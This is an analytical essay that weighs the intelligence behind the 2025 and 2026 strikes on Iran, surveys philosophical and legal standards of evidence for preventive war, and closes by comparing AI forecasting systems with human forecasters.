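
The firmest evidence was about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock of near weapons-grade uranium at 440.9 kg on the day Israel attacked, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. PBS's *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says* reports that the stock grew by almost 50% between February and May 2025, while Iran and the United States were holding talks. A country that wanted a bomb would make such material, but so might one that wanted something to bargain with.

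USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* gives a late 2024 estimate that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, but would probably need several months or more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

Israel's assessments are known mainly from its leaders' statements and from leaks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the attack by warning that Iran could soon produce a weapon: "It could be a year. It could be within a few months." Taken literally, his warning is compatible with the American consensus that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, though The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* considers the two at odds. His figure is close to the usual estimate of how long Iran would need *after* deciding. The disagreement was over whether Iran had decided, and his warning about what Iran "could" do does not settle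 that. President Trump did contradict his own agencies, saying that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, was wrong to say Iran was not building a weapon.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board on 9 June that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. He said inspectors could not tell whether the material was still outside their control (IAEA, 2025). Three days later the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The finding concerned concealment and poor cooperation, which made a secret weapons programme harder to rule out but did not establish that one existed.

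OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025) reports Iran's reply that it was not seeking weapons and that the IAEA had carried out 493 of its 682 inspections in Iran. Those inspections are reassuring about the sites that inspectors visited, but the worry was about sites they did not know of.

### February 2026

The evidence was much poorer before the second war. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the first war began and withdrew its inspectors soon afterwards. Iran later let them back into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated the day before the second war, describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. There was also activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but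 satellite images could not show its purpose.

American agencies had assessed earlier that year that Iran was not actively building a nuclear weapon, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sources* (2026). In her written testimony to the Senate in March, quoted by Asianet Newsable, Gabbard stated that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. In the spoken version, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure. Both could be true, since Iran could have cleared tunnels without installing centrifuges, but the spoken version would have alarmed senators more.

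Gabbard also told the senators that Iran could begin developing a usable intercontinental missile before 2035 if it tried. On 1 March, officials admitted to congressional staff that intelligence did not suggest Iran had been preparing to strike the United States first. Newser's *US Intelligence Did Not Suggest Preemptive Strike From Iran* (2026) reports that they pointed instead to a general threat from Iran's missiles and allied militias, although at least one source maintained that Iran had been an imminent threat.

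Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* reports that when senators asked whether the threat had been imminent, Gabbard left that judgment to the president. This was a mistake, because intelligence agencies are responsible for judging how likely an attack is and how soon it might come.

Trump gave several aims for the war, including destroying Iran's ballistic missiles and ensuring that it never had a nuclear weapon. In September he said that Iran had been "very close" to getting one, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the June strikes had obliterated the programme. Iran would not have been very close without an enrichment plant in operation or under construction, so either he overstated the threat or the June strikes had achieved far less than he claimed.

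### The case for striking

A defender of the June 2025 strikes can accept that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Iran had so much uranium enriched to 60% that it could have produced enough for a weapon within weeks of deciding to, and then hidden it. Building the warhead would take longer but could be done in a small workshop that satellites would not detect. On this view, a government that waited for evidence of a decision would get it too late to act. Iran's record of concealment strengthens this argument, as do its leaders' decades of calls for Israel's destruction.

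The American consensus may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* argues that the agencies' 2007 finding that Iran had halted its weapons programme depended on a change of definition, because the estimate did not treat enrichment beyond civilian needs as a sign of military intent. A government can gather everything it needs for a bomb without having decided to build one. That is a reason to worry about how quickly it could decide to, but it is not evidence that it has.

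The argument in 2026 was more about opportunity. According to ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), Netanyahu and senior aides told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. In the threshold formula, an enemy's weakness reduces the harm from a strike and raises the share of threats that a strike prevents. Both effects lower the threshold for striking, but neither makes the threat more likely to be real. Iran's weakness may also have reduced the danger of leaving it alone.

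The traffic at Isfahan was a better reason to strike quickly. If Iran was moving its uranium to unknown places, each week of delay could make a later strike less effective. But Iran might equally have been repairing the entrance, and bombs would not necessarily reach uranium that deep underground.

### The case against

Both attacks interrupted efforts that might have produced better evidence. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection. Israel attacked the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. On 26 February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators met for what PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes as the third round of talks that year. Technical discussions were due in the week of 2 March, but the war began on 28 February.

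An inspection could have established whether the new plant contained centrifuges or uranium, though neither meeting would have revealed what Iran's leaders intended. A warhead was probably months away at the earliest, so waiting a few weeks carried little risk unless Iran used the time to hide its uranium stock.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument before the second war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. Vance argued that sanctions were already hurting Iran and that a deal would be risky but cheaper than war. If talks failed, Trump would have more legitimacy for a swift and overwhelming attack. Waiting would therefore have kept the option of striking and might have made it more valuable.

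The first war also destroyed evidence. Before the war, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. A year later, the IAEA could give no information about the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. Iran shares the blame, because it refused access it was legally bound to give. But its refusal was weak evidence of a weapons programme. Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged sites at least once by February 2026, and a country that has just been bombed has an obvious reason to conceal what survived. Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while threats against it continued.

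### The warnings about war

Days before the second war, Trump asked Gabbard whether a full-scale attack was the right choice. According to ynet, Gabbard warned that Iran would probably move to close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil, and would attack American forces and allies across the region. Killing Khamenei could also bring in a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons. Senior officers warned of American casualties and depleted munitions stocks.

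The warning about Khamenei's successors undermines the main argument for the war, because it implies that force might lead Iran to build the bomb the war was meant to prevent. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Iran would build a bomb if left alone, and that a war would stop half of such attempts. Suppose also that if Iran would otherwise have held back, a war had a 20% chance of persuading it to build one. The war would then prevent a bomb in 10% of cases and cause one in 16%, raising the overall chance of an Iranian bomb from 20% to 26%.

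Nobody has published the probabilities the agencies attached to these warnings, and some of the warnings may have been tentative. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* reports that the CIA presented Khamenei's replacement by hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, as only one possibility. The account of Gabbard's meeting also appeared six months into a war that was going badly, when officials had reason to say they had warned against it.

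Trump also heard more encouraging advice. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, reportedly assured him that they could manage any complications. According to a media report cited by Just Security, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had promised Netanyahu a quick and successful uprising in Iran, and Netanyahu passed this promise on to Trump.

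### The plots that nobody could verify

Israel also warned that Iran meant to kill Trump. Banco (2026), in *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump*, reported for Reuters on 13 August that American intelligence could not independently verify several of these warnings. The warnings began before the June 2025 war and intensified before the decision to go to war in February. One described a sniper, and another described someone with a knife at a large public event. In the most detailed warning, given before the July 2026 NATO summit in Turkey, Israel said Iran might fire a shoulder-launched missile at the president's aircraft. Turkish intelligence found no evidence for it either.

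According to a report in Asharq Al-Awsat, the CIA several times had "low confidence" in Israeli intelligence about Iranian threats. Israeli officials sometimes briefed the White House directly, so Trump's advisers could hear a warning before American analysts had assessed it. Reuters had previously reported that, before launching the war, Trump considered Israeli intelligence about an assassination attempt.

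An Israeli embassy spokesperson denied that Israel was using intelligence to influence American policy, and said the same critics would accuse it of concealment if it withheld such information. This is a fair reply, because an ally that believes a president is in danger should say so. But when Israel reported a new plot during a strained ceasefire, some American officials suggested to CNN that it might be trying to sway Trump's decision on further military action (*Israel shared intelligence with US of Iranian plot to assassinate Trump*).

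An unverified warning can still be true. American agencies had long believed that Iran wanted revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani in 2020, and New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* (2026) notes that the Justice Department had released details of two earlier plots. The base rate of such plots was therefore not negligible, though a warning from an ally that wants a war should be given less weight.

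How much verification a warning needs also depends on the proposed response. At the summit, the Secret Service secretly moved Trump to another aircraft. This was a minor precaution that harmed nobody, so it made sense even if the chance of an attack was very small. The warning would have had to be far more reliable to justify a war. Even proof of a plot would not have shown that Iran was building a nuclear weapon.

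### Was it an intelligence failure?

O'Neill argues in Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) that the intelligence agencies did their job in 2026 and the president made the mistake. In O'Neill's account, the agencies reported on Iran's capabilities, uncertainties about its nuclear timeline and the vulnerability of the Strait of Hormuz, but Trump preferred the people who made war sound manageable. O'Neill calls this "permission capture", meaning that sound intelligence loses influence because a leader values advice that permits action over advice that complicates it. Advisers notice this preference and learn to give advice that permits action.

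O'Neill rejects the more forgiving view that the evidence was disputed and Trump made a defensible choice that turned out badly. His reason is that senior officials did not hedge about the Israeli plan for regime change. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called it "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a single profanity.

This is good evidence that Trump had no reason to expect the regime to fall, but weaker evidence about the decision as a whole, because someone could think regime change absurd and still favour bombing missile factories. By O'Neill's own account, Caine set out the risks without recommending for or against an attack. That and the reported assurances that the military could cope suggest that the advice on a limited campaign was more divided than the advice on regime change.

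The agencies may also have been functioning less well than O'Neill's argument suggests. Reuters' sources said that the CIA had stopped working on joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views, and that the council was producing fewer assessments of Iran. A president can more easily dismiss an unwelcome warning if it comes from one official instead of all the agencies together.

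Responsible Statecraft puts more of the blame on institutions. It argues that the deeper problem is often a system that cannot or will not accept bad news, as before the Iraq war, when officials favoured information that supported an ambitious policy. The Middle East Forum blames the analysts for misjudging Iran's intentions. Its criticism concerns whether Iran wanted a bomb, while O'Neill's best evidence concerns what a war would do, so both could be partly right.

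### Results so far

The June 2025 attacks hit an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material. Trump claimed that the attacks had obliterated the programme. Hegseth said they had set it back by years, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. The Bulwark reported that Grossi considered the damage "severe" but not "total" and warned that Iran could resume enrichment within months. Iranian officials later said that the damage had stopped enrichment, but the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

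The second war added less to the nuclear damage. Satellite images showed damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. After three months of fighting, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear programme, as The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reports. Iran's missile forces suffered more. American sources estimated after about a month that a third of the arsenal was gone and that another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*

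By late August 2026 the fighting had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, and wounded 756 Americans. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guards remained in control. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but they missed its 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement. On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing exchanges of strikes. The United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. There had been 37 attacks on shipping in October, the most in any month of the war.

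Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks about monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Al-Monitor suggests that the war may be strengthening Iran's case for a weapon. That is plausible, since Iran stopped short of building a bomb and two nuclear-armed states attacked it anyway. But it is a judgment about motives, and nobody has shown that Iran has decided to build one.

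### What the outcome can and cannot test

The outcome is a fair test of the predictions about what war would do. Iran did attack shipping in the strait and American bases, and the regime has survived. Trump's forecast that the war would be over within six weeks was wrong. Gabbard's warning about a harder-line government has been only partly tested. Hardliners are in charge, but it is not yet known whether they are more willing to build a bomb than Khamenei was.

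Other estimates could be tested if somebody gained access to the evidence. Inspectors could count the uranium and examine the plant at Isfahan. Documents or witnesses might show whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon by June 2025, but nobody has occupied Iran and searched for them, as the Americans did in Iraq.

No one can test what Iran would have done if left alone, so the deaths averted that Dershowitz cites in defending the 2025 attack can't be verified. The eight months between the wars provide little evidence either way. If Iran made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants in that time, the strikes may have deterred it, or it may never have been determined to build a bomb.

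Future events will be just as ambiguous. If Iran tests a bomb in 2028, supporters of the strikes will say that it always wanted one, and opponents will say that the attacks persuaded it. Suppose the chance of such a test was 90% if Iran was already determined to build a bomb in 2025, and 60% if the attacks changed its mind. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, so the test would raise a 30% estimate that Iran was already determined in 2025 to about 39%.

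## What standard of evidence should be required, and who should judge it?

Before both the invasion of Iraq and the strikes on Iran, the governments that wanted to use force also decided whether their evidence was good enough. Under the threshold formula, they can sometimes attack on quite weak evidence. With a threshold of 33%, a government may attack even when there is a 65% chance that its target would have done nothing. Many people think killing requires better evidence than this, even when attacking has a lower expected loss than waiting.

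### Must the evidence be nearly certain?

*Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, by the philosopher Randall Dipert (2006), argues that the morality of preventive war depends on how well a government can justify its belief in the threat. Dipert imagines a nation that knows, as surely as if it had a mathematical proof, that another will attack it in two years. Many more people would die if it waited, and only force can stop the attack. Dipert thinks the nation may strike immediately. On his view, imminence matters only because evidence usually improves as an attack gets closer, so requiring an attack to be imminent is a sensible rule of thumb for people who are often wrong.

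In *Just Strike*, a thesis on pre-emptive self-defence, Huntsman (2018) describes a soldier in Afghanistan who sees a man digging beside a road that convoys use and believes from a distance that he is planting a bomb. No convoy is near. An American soldier could fire because American rules allow force against "hostile intent", but a British, French or German soldier could not because those countries require an immediate threat. The stricter rule leaves time to find out whether the man is only mending a ditch.

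Governments never have the certainty of a proof, but Dipert thinks some will have enough evidence to meet any reasonable standard. In the past, governments fought defensive wars on the evidence of a hand-carried message or a telegram about a distant attack. He argues that equally reliable evidence of a future attack should also be enough, and that modern sensors make such evidence more common. But sensors mostly improve the evidence about capability. The attack described in a telegram had either happened or not, whereas an opponent may not yet have decided whether to attack.

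Dipert would require evidence that makes the threat "all but certain" and comes from sources that have usually been right. The government must also have looked for evidence against the threat. To quantify this standard, he ran computer simulations in which two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players mostly copied the opponent's last move. Others also struck when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes, by mistake, when it was not. With some settings, preventive strikes reduced the total destruction to both sides. But total destruction rose if much more than about 10% of these strikes were mistaken, and Dipert infers that a government's evidence should be about 90% accurate.

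That figure is weakly supported. Dipert admits that it was highly sensitive to the payoffs he chose, and his description is not entirely clear about what the 10% measures. Suppose an opponent is about to attack on 10 turns out of 100, and a player strikes on half of those. If the player also strikes on 10% of the other 90, it makes nine mistaken strikes and five justified ones, so 64% of its strikes are mistaken.

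A government also has to estimate its own accuracy, a value Dipert chose himself in the simulations. If a government as overconfident as the NATO officials in Friedman's survey struck only when it felt 90% sure, 42% of its strikes would be mistaken.

Dipert suggests an outside check. If a government cannot persuade like-minded states, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, he takes this as strong evidence that its case is too weak. On Iraq, he thought German and French opposition counted against the United States, but that support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough. Their support was weaker evidence than he supposed, because allied services can share a bad source, as some did with Curveball, and governments sometimes support a powerful ally for other reasons. A refusal is stronger evidence, because a government that refuses such an ally risks harming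 its own interests.

### Luban's rule against preventive war

Another philosopher, David Luban, would not let each government decide on its own evidence. In an essay first published in English in 2004, he rejects any general doctrine that permits preventive war (Luban 2016). He thinks the rule against using force first exists mainly to prevent wars, not to protect sovereignty, so he judges a permission to strike first by what would happen if every state had it. He fears that wars would become frequent and routine. A loose doctrine could even permit war over a threat to a country's rising standard of living, or over a danger that the target had not deliberately created.

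Dipert applies almost the same test and gets a different answer. He asks what would happen if every nation struck in the same circumstances, and concludes that a few carefully chosen preventive wars would make the world safer. He argues that a state that promised never to strike first would encourage its enemies to prepare until they attacked. Debs and Monteiro's model partly supports him, because the weak state arms if the strong state never strikes without proof. But the model also predicts that many strikes will hit states that are not arming.

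Luban and Dipert disagree less in practice than they seem to. Luban is willing to consider a limited doctrine that allows striking first against rogue states, which he identifies partly by their record of violence. An attacker can misuse the "rogue state" label, but outsiders can check a record of past wars more easily than secret intelligence about future ones. Dipert's standard lacks this advantage, and an overconfident government would often believe it had met it.

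Evidence of a threat is also not enough to justify striking first if the threat is small. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) argue that no state may demand zero risk, because using force to reduce its own risk usually shifts that risk onto other people, many of them innocent. They suggest comparing the threat with dangers the public already tolerates, such as crime and disease. Suppose a country tolerates 5,000 murders a year and faces a 1% annual chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives a year. If its citizens demand a war to remove that risk but will not pay for more police, they are probably not weighing the risks sensibly. Blum and Luban treat this only as a presumption, since people can have good reasons to fear a foreign enemy more than an equally deadly disease.

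### Killing people for what others might do

Even conclusive evidence might not justify a preventive war. Jeff McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle’s Tanner Lectures*, imagines a country whose leaders are secretly planning to start an unjust war in a year. The only effective defence is to attack its army now. But the soldiers know nothing of the plan and are training at their bases as usual, so it is hard to see how they have lost their right not to be killed.

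According to McMahan, the usual theory of just war permits attacks only on people who pose a threat. This would rule out all preventive war, because its targets are not yet fighting. He thinks the theory is wrong, but he also rejects the argument that the other state's soldiers are legitimate targets because they will attack later. In a long war with universal conscription, that argument would also make children in their last years of school legitimate targets.

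He answers that soldiers who chose to join the army committed themselves to fight when ordered, and that these soldiers have the bad luck to serve leaders who are about to give an unjust order. He concedes that this does not cover soldiers who were forced to join, who would refuse the order, or who will have left the army before their leaders attack. The side striking first cannot tell these soldiers from the rest, so a preventive war almost inevitably involves deliberately killing some innocent people.

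The expected number of innocent soldiers killed is higher when the threat is uncertain. Suppose a strike kills 1,000 soldiers and there is a 70% chance that their leaders are planning an attack. If they are, 80% of the soldiers meet McMahan's conditions, so 200 are innocent. If they are not, none meet the conditions and all 1,000 are innocent. The expected number of innocent soldiers killed is therefore 440 (70% of 200 plus 30% of 1,000).

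Alexander points out that defenders can never be certain of an attack. If the risk of killing someone who would not have attacked ruled out preventive strikes, it would therefore rule out all self-defence. This answers the objection from uncertainty, but it is only a partial reply because the soldiers McMahan describes seem innocent even when the attack is certain to come.

Rights can also enter the calculation as weights. Huntsman takes this kind of method from the philosopher Seth Lazar and calls it a "rights-based expected utility approach". Suppose a strike would kill 100 soldiers and prevent an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and that the soldiers' deaths count only if the threat is not real. If all the deaths that count are equally bad, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If wrongly killing one person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, the threshold is 1,000/2,000,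 or 50%.

This method accounts for both rights and uncertainty, but no evidence can show whether the weight should be three or ten. A weight of three would put the threshold at 23%. An infinite weight would forbid striking unless the threat was certain, which would also rule out ordinary self-defence.

### What courts require

International courts have had to decide how strong the evidence for self-defence must be, although mostly for attacks that a state says have already happened. Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds four standards in their decisions. The courts do not attach probabilities to these standards, so the figures in the table are only illustrations. The last column uses the odds form of the threshold formula to show when requiring each probability would minimise expected cost.

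| Standard | What the evidence must show | Illustrative probability | Harm of a mistaken strike, compared with the net harm a justified one prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | It points towards the claim | None | None |
| Preponderance | The claim is more likely than not | 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely than not | 75% | 3 times |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The claim is virtually indisputable | 95% | 19 times |

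A fixed standard of evidence therefore sets the same threshold for every strike, whatever the possible losses. In the example with a threshold of 33%, a mistaken strike causes a loss of 20 and a justified one prevents a loss of 40. If the chance of attack is 60%, striking would reduce the expected loss by 16, but a government that has to wait for 75% can't strike. The stricter standard makes sense only if wrongful killing deserves extra weight or governments tend to overestimate threats.

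The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has never said which standard of evidence applies to claims of self-defence. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, it rejected some of the American evidence as "insufficient" without saying what would have been sufficient. It did much the same in 2003, when the United States tried to justify its attacks on Iranian oil platforms, and three of the court's judges criticised it for not stating a standard. Green infers from the wording of both judgments that the court was looking for clear and convincing evidence, but parts of a 2005 judgment on Uganda's actions in Congo contradict this.

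Green wants one explicit standard for deciding whether an attack has happened and who carried it out. States decide for themselves, at least at first, whether they are acting in self-defence, so the claim is easy to abuse. If governments knew what they would later have to prove, they would have more reason to collect the evidence before acting.

A strict standard of proof prevents strikes when the evidence looks weak, but it does little to prevent them when bad evidence is convincing. The American agencies' 2025 judgment on Iran left at most a 45% chance that its leaders had decided to restart the weapons programme, which would fail even the preponderance standard. In 2002, however, the same agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a court that trusted them might well have found the evidence clear and convincing.

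### Honest mistakes

A government can meet any standard short of certainty and still be wrong about the threat. Dipert thinks that the decision to strike is right if the government had strong reasons to believe in the threat, but that the strike itself is justified only if the threat was also real. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, objects to theories that base justification only on the facts, because nobody can use them to decide how to act. People who must decide whether to strike have only their beliefs about the facts.

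When a state strikes by mistake, the law could excuse every honest mistake, only those that were also reasonable, or none, which lawyers call strict liability. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021), about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down, recommends strict liability. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) describes the treatment of such mistakes as fragmented across four branches of international law. A possible compromise is to hold the state responsible but reduce the compensation it owes if its mistake was reasonable.

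Excusing every honest mistake would give governments little reason to check their evidence. Strict liability gives them a good reason and makes them pay for foreign deaths they might otherwise ignore. Reducing the payment for reasonable mistakes would weaken these incentives, and the victims' families lose just as much when the mistake was reasonable.

Human rights courts look closely at how a mistake came about. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told. But it ruled by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because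 the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

The same court later heard a case over Flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to the University of Nottingham's *HRLC intervenes in ECtHR Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the international lawyers Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah submitted a brief on how the court should treat a mistake of fact under the right to life. In July 2025 the court held Russia responsible. It thought whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but that Russia had not taken the measures needed to identify targets accurately.

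Individuals are more likely than states to escape blame. *Mistakes in War* (2024) describes the American bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The American military disciplined 16 service members but called the bombing a "tragic accident" and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

It is less clear whether a mistake excuses a state that claims self-defence against another state. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the mistake in shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, because the United States settled the case in 1996, paying compensation without accepting legal responsibility. Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash* reports that Iran has appealed against a decision to consider the merits of the case over the Ukrainian airliner.

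### Review before and after a strike

Courts usually become involved years after a strike, if at all. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted outsiders to examine the evidence beforehand as well. Their scheme, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), has several steps:

1. A state that proposes a preventive strike enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
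2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to a later review.
3. After the strike, an impartial body checks whether the state's claims were accurate and the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, either the states that struck or the states that opposed the strike face sanctions.
5. If the Security Council blocks the strike, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own procedures for review.

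Under this scheme, American officials would have had a strong reason to find out who Curveball was before Colin Powell addressed the Security Council. States that opposed the war would also have had to defend their own estimates.

The penalties would be hard to apply fairly. Suppose a state opposes a strike because it puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and the attack comes. Even if the state's estimates were perfectly calibrated, this would happen in one out of five such cases. Reviewers could instead score the probabilities each state gave over many cases, but preventive wars are too rare for such a score to mean much.

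Missed attacks are easier to prove than mistaken strikes, so the penalties might also fall mostly on states that opposed strikes. That would encourage other states to approve strikes.

Sanctions against a powerful state are unlikely in any case. Dipert notes that each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any attempt by the council to judge and punish it, and that none would allow such an attempt to succeed.

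Secrecy is another obstacle. Erakat's *New Imminence in the Time of Obama* describes weekly meetings at which President Obama and his advisers looked through slides of suspected militants and decided who was an imminent threat, even though the killing could come up to two years later. Nobody outside the government could check these judgments, because the intelligence was secret. Erakat proposes that states either create a body to review such uses of force, possibly under the Security Council, or keep the traditional rule on imminence, which other states can verify more easily.

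Governments have good reasons to keep their evidence secret before a strike, since a leak could warn the target or expose a spy. Review is easier afterwards, because the target already knows about the strike. A government could deposit a sealed copy of its evidence and probability estimates before striking, so that it could not change them later to strengthen its case. Spies might still be at risk, and a reviewer would see only what the government had chosen to deposit. But if a government refused to show its evidence even to a small panel years later, others would have reason to doubt its case.

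### When any one government can strike

Without a shared judge, the government most convinced of the threat decides whether to strike, even if others disagree. In 2007 President Bush declined to bomb the Syrian reactor, but Israel bombed it. The two governments may have disagreed partly because Israel was in more danger, but Israel would also have bombed the reactor if it had misjudged the evidence.

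Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone wants the best for everyone else and nobody is biased. If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

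If ten governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a strike warranted, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring this down to 5%, each government would have to reduce its chance of error to about 0.5%. A standard of evidence strict enough for one government acting alone may therefore be much too loose when any of ten could strike.

Requiring some of the ten governments to agree would also help. The table assumes that each has a 60% chance of recognising a real threat, and again that their errors are independent.

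| Who must agree | Chance of a strike if the threat is unreal | Chance of a strike if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 40% | Over 99% |
| Any two | 9% | Over 99% |
| Any three | 1% | 99% |
| Any six | Less than 0.001% | 63% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 0.6% |

If ten governments assessed the same threat, and any one of them had to persuade two others before striking, they would make far fewer mistaken strikes and would hardly ever miss a real threat. But this depends on their errors being independent. If all ten relied on the same defector, or on copies of the same AI system, they would tend to be wrong together, and requiring three of them to agree would add little protection.

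Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning. If that is impossible, each can ask what it would believe if it knew everyone else had decided against acting, and lower its estimate accordingly. Or they can leave the decision to a vote, an institution or even one member chosen arbitrarily, while continuing to disagree in private.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

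*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that many advances came from mavericks whom a rule of conformity would have stopped, but replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession against the paper. The objection is weaker for war than for science, because other scientists can correct a maverick's bad theory, but nobody can undo the deaths from a mistaken strike.

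A veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 20% chance of wrongly opposing a justified strike, the chance of at least one veto would be about 67%. Buchanan and Keohane's coalition of democracies would offer a way round a mistaken veto. But a government that can take its case to two bodies needs to convince only one. If each body had an independent 5% chance of approving a mistaken strike, the chance of approval would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

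## How well can AI systems judge the probability of a distant threat?

The estimates discussed so far came from people, but language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions, can now make them too. On questions about the next few months, the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Most of these systems combine one or more language models with software that searches the news.

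### Contests with human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten best bots. In the spring of 2026, it gave both teams the same 99 questions, all about events due by May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

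The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is

100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

If the professionals give an event a 61% chance, the bots give it 50%, and it happens, the professionals gain about 20 points. This scoring rule is a version of the logarithmic score that Tetlock and colleagues prefer for rare disasters.

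In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led the bots by an average of 20 points a question, according to Metaculus. The lead fell to 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, says the summer lead was too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. His figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

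A second contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, because the newest models and the superforecasters answered different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters still led by 0.017, roughly as much as models had improved in the previous year. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as those predictions age.

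Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that few of the questions resembled the new geopolitical problems that governments face. Both points are fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

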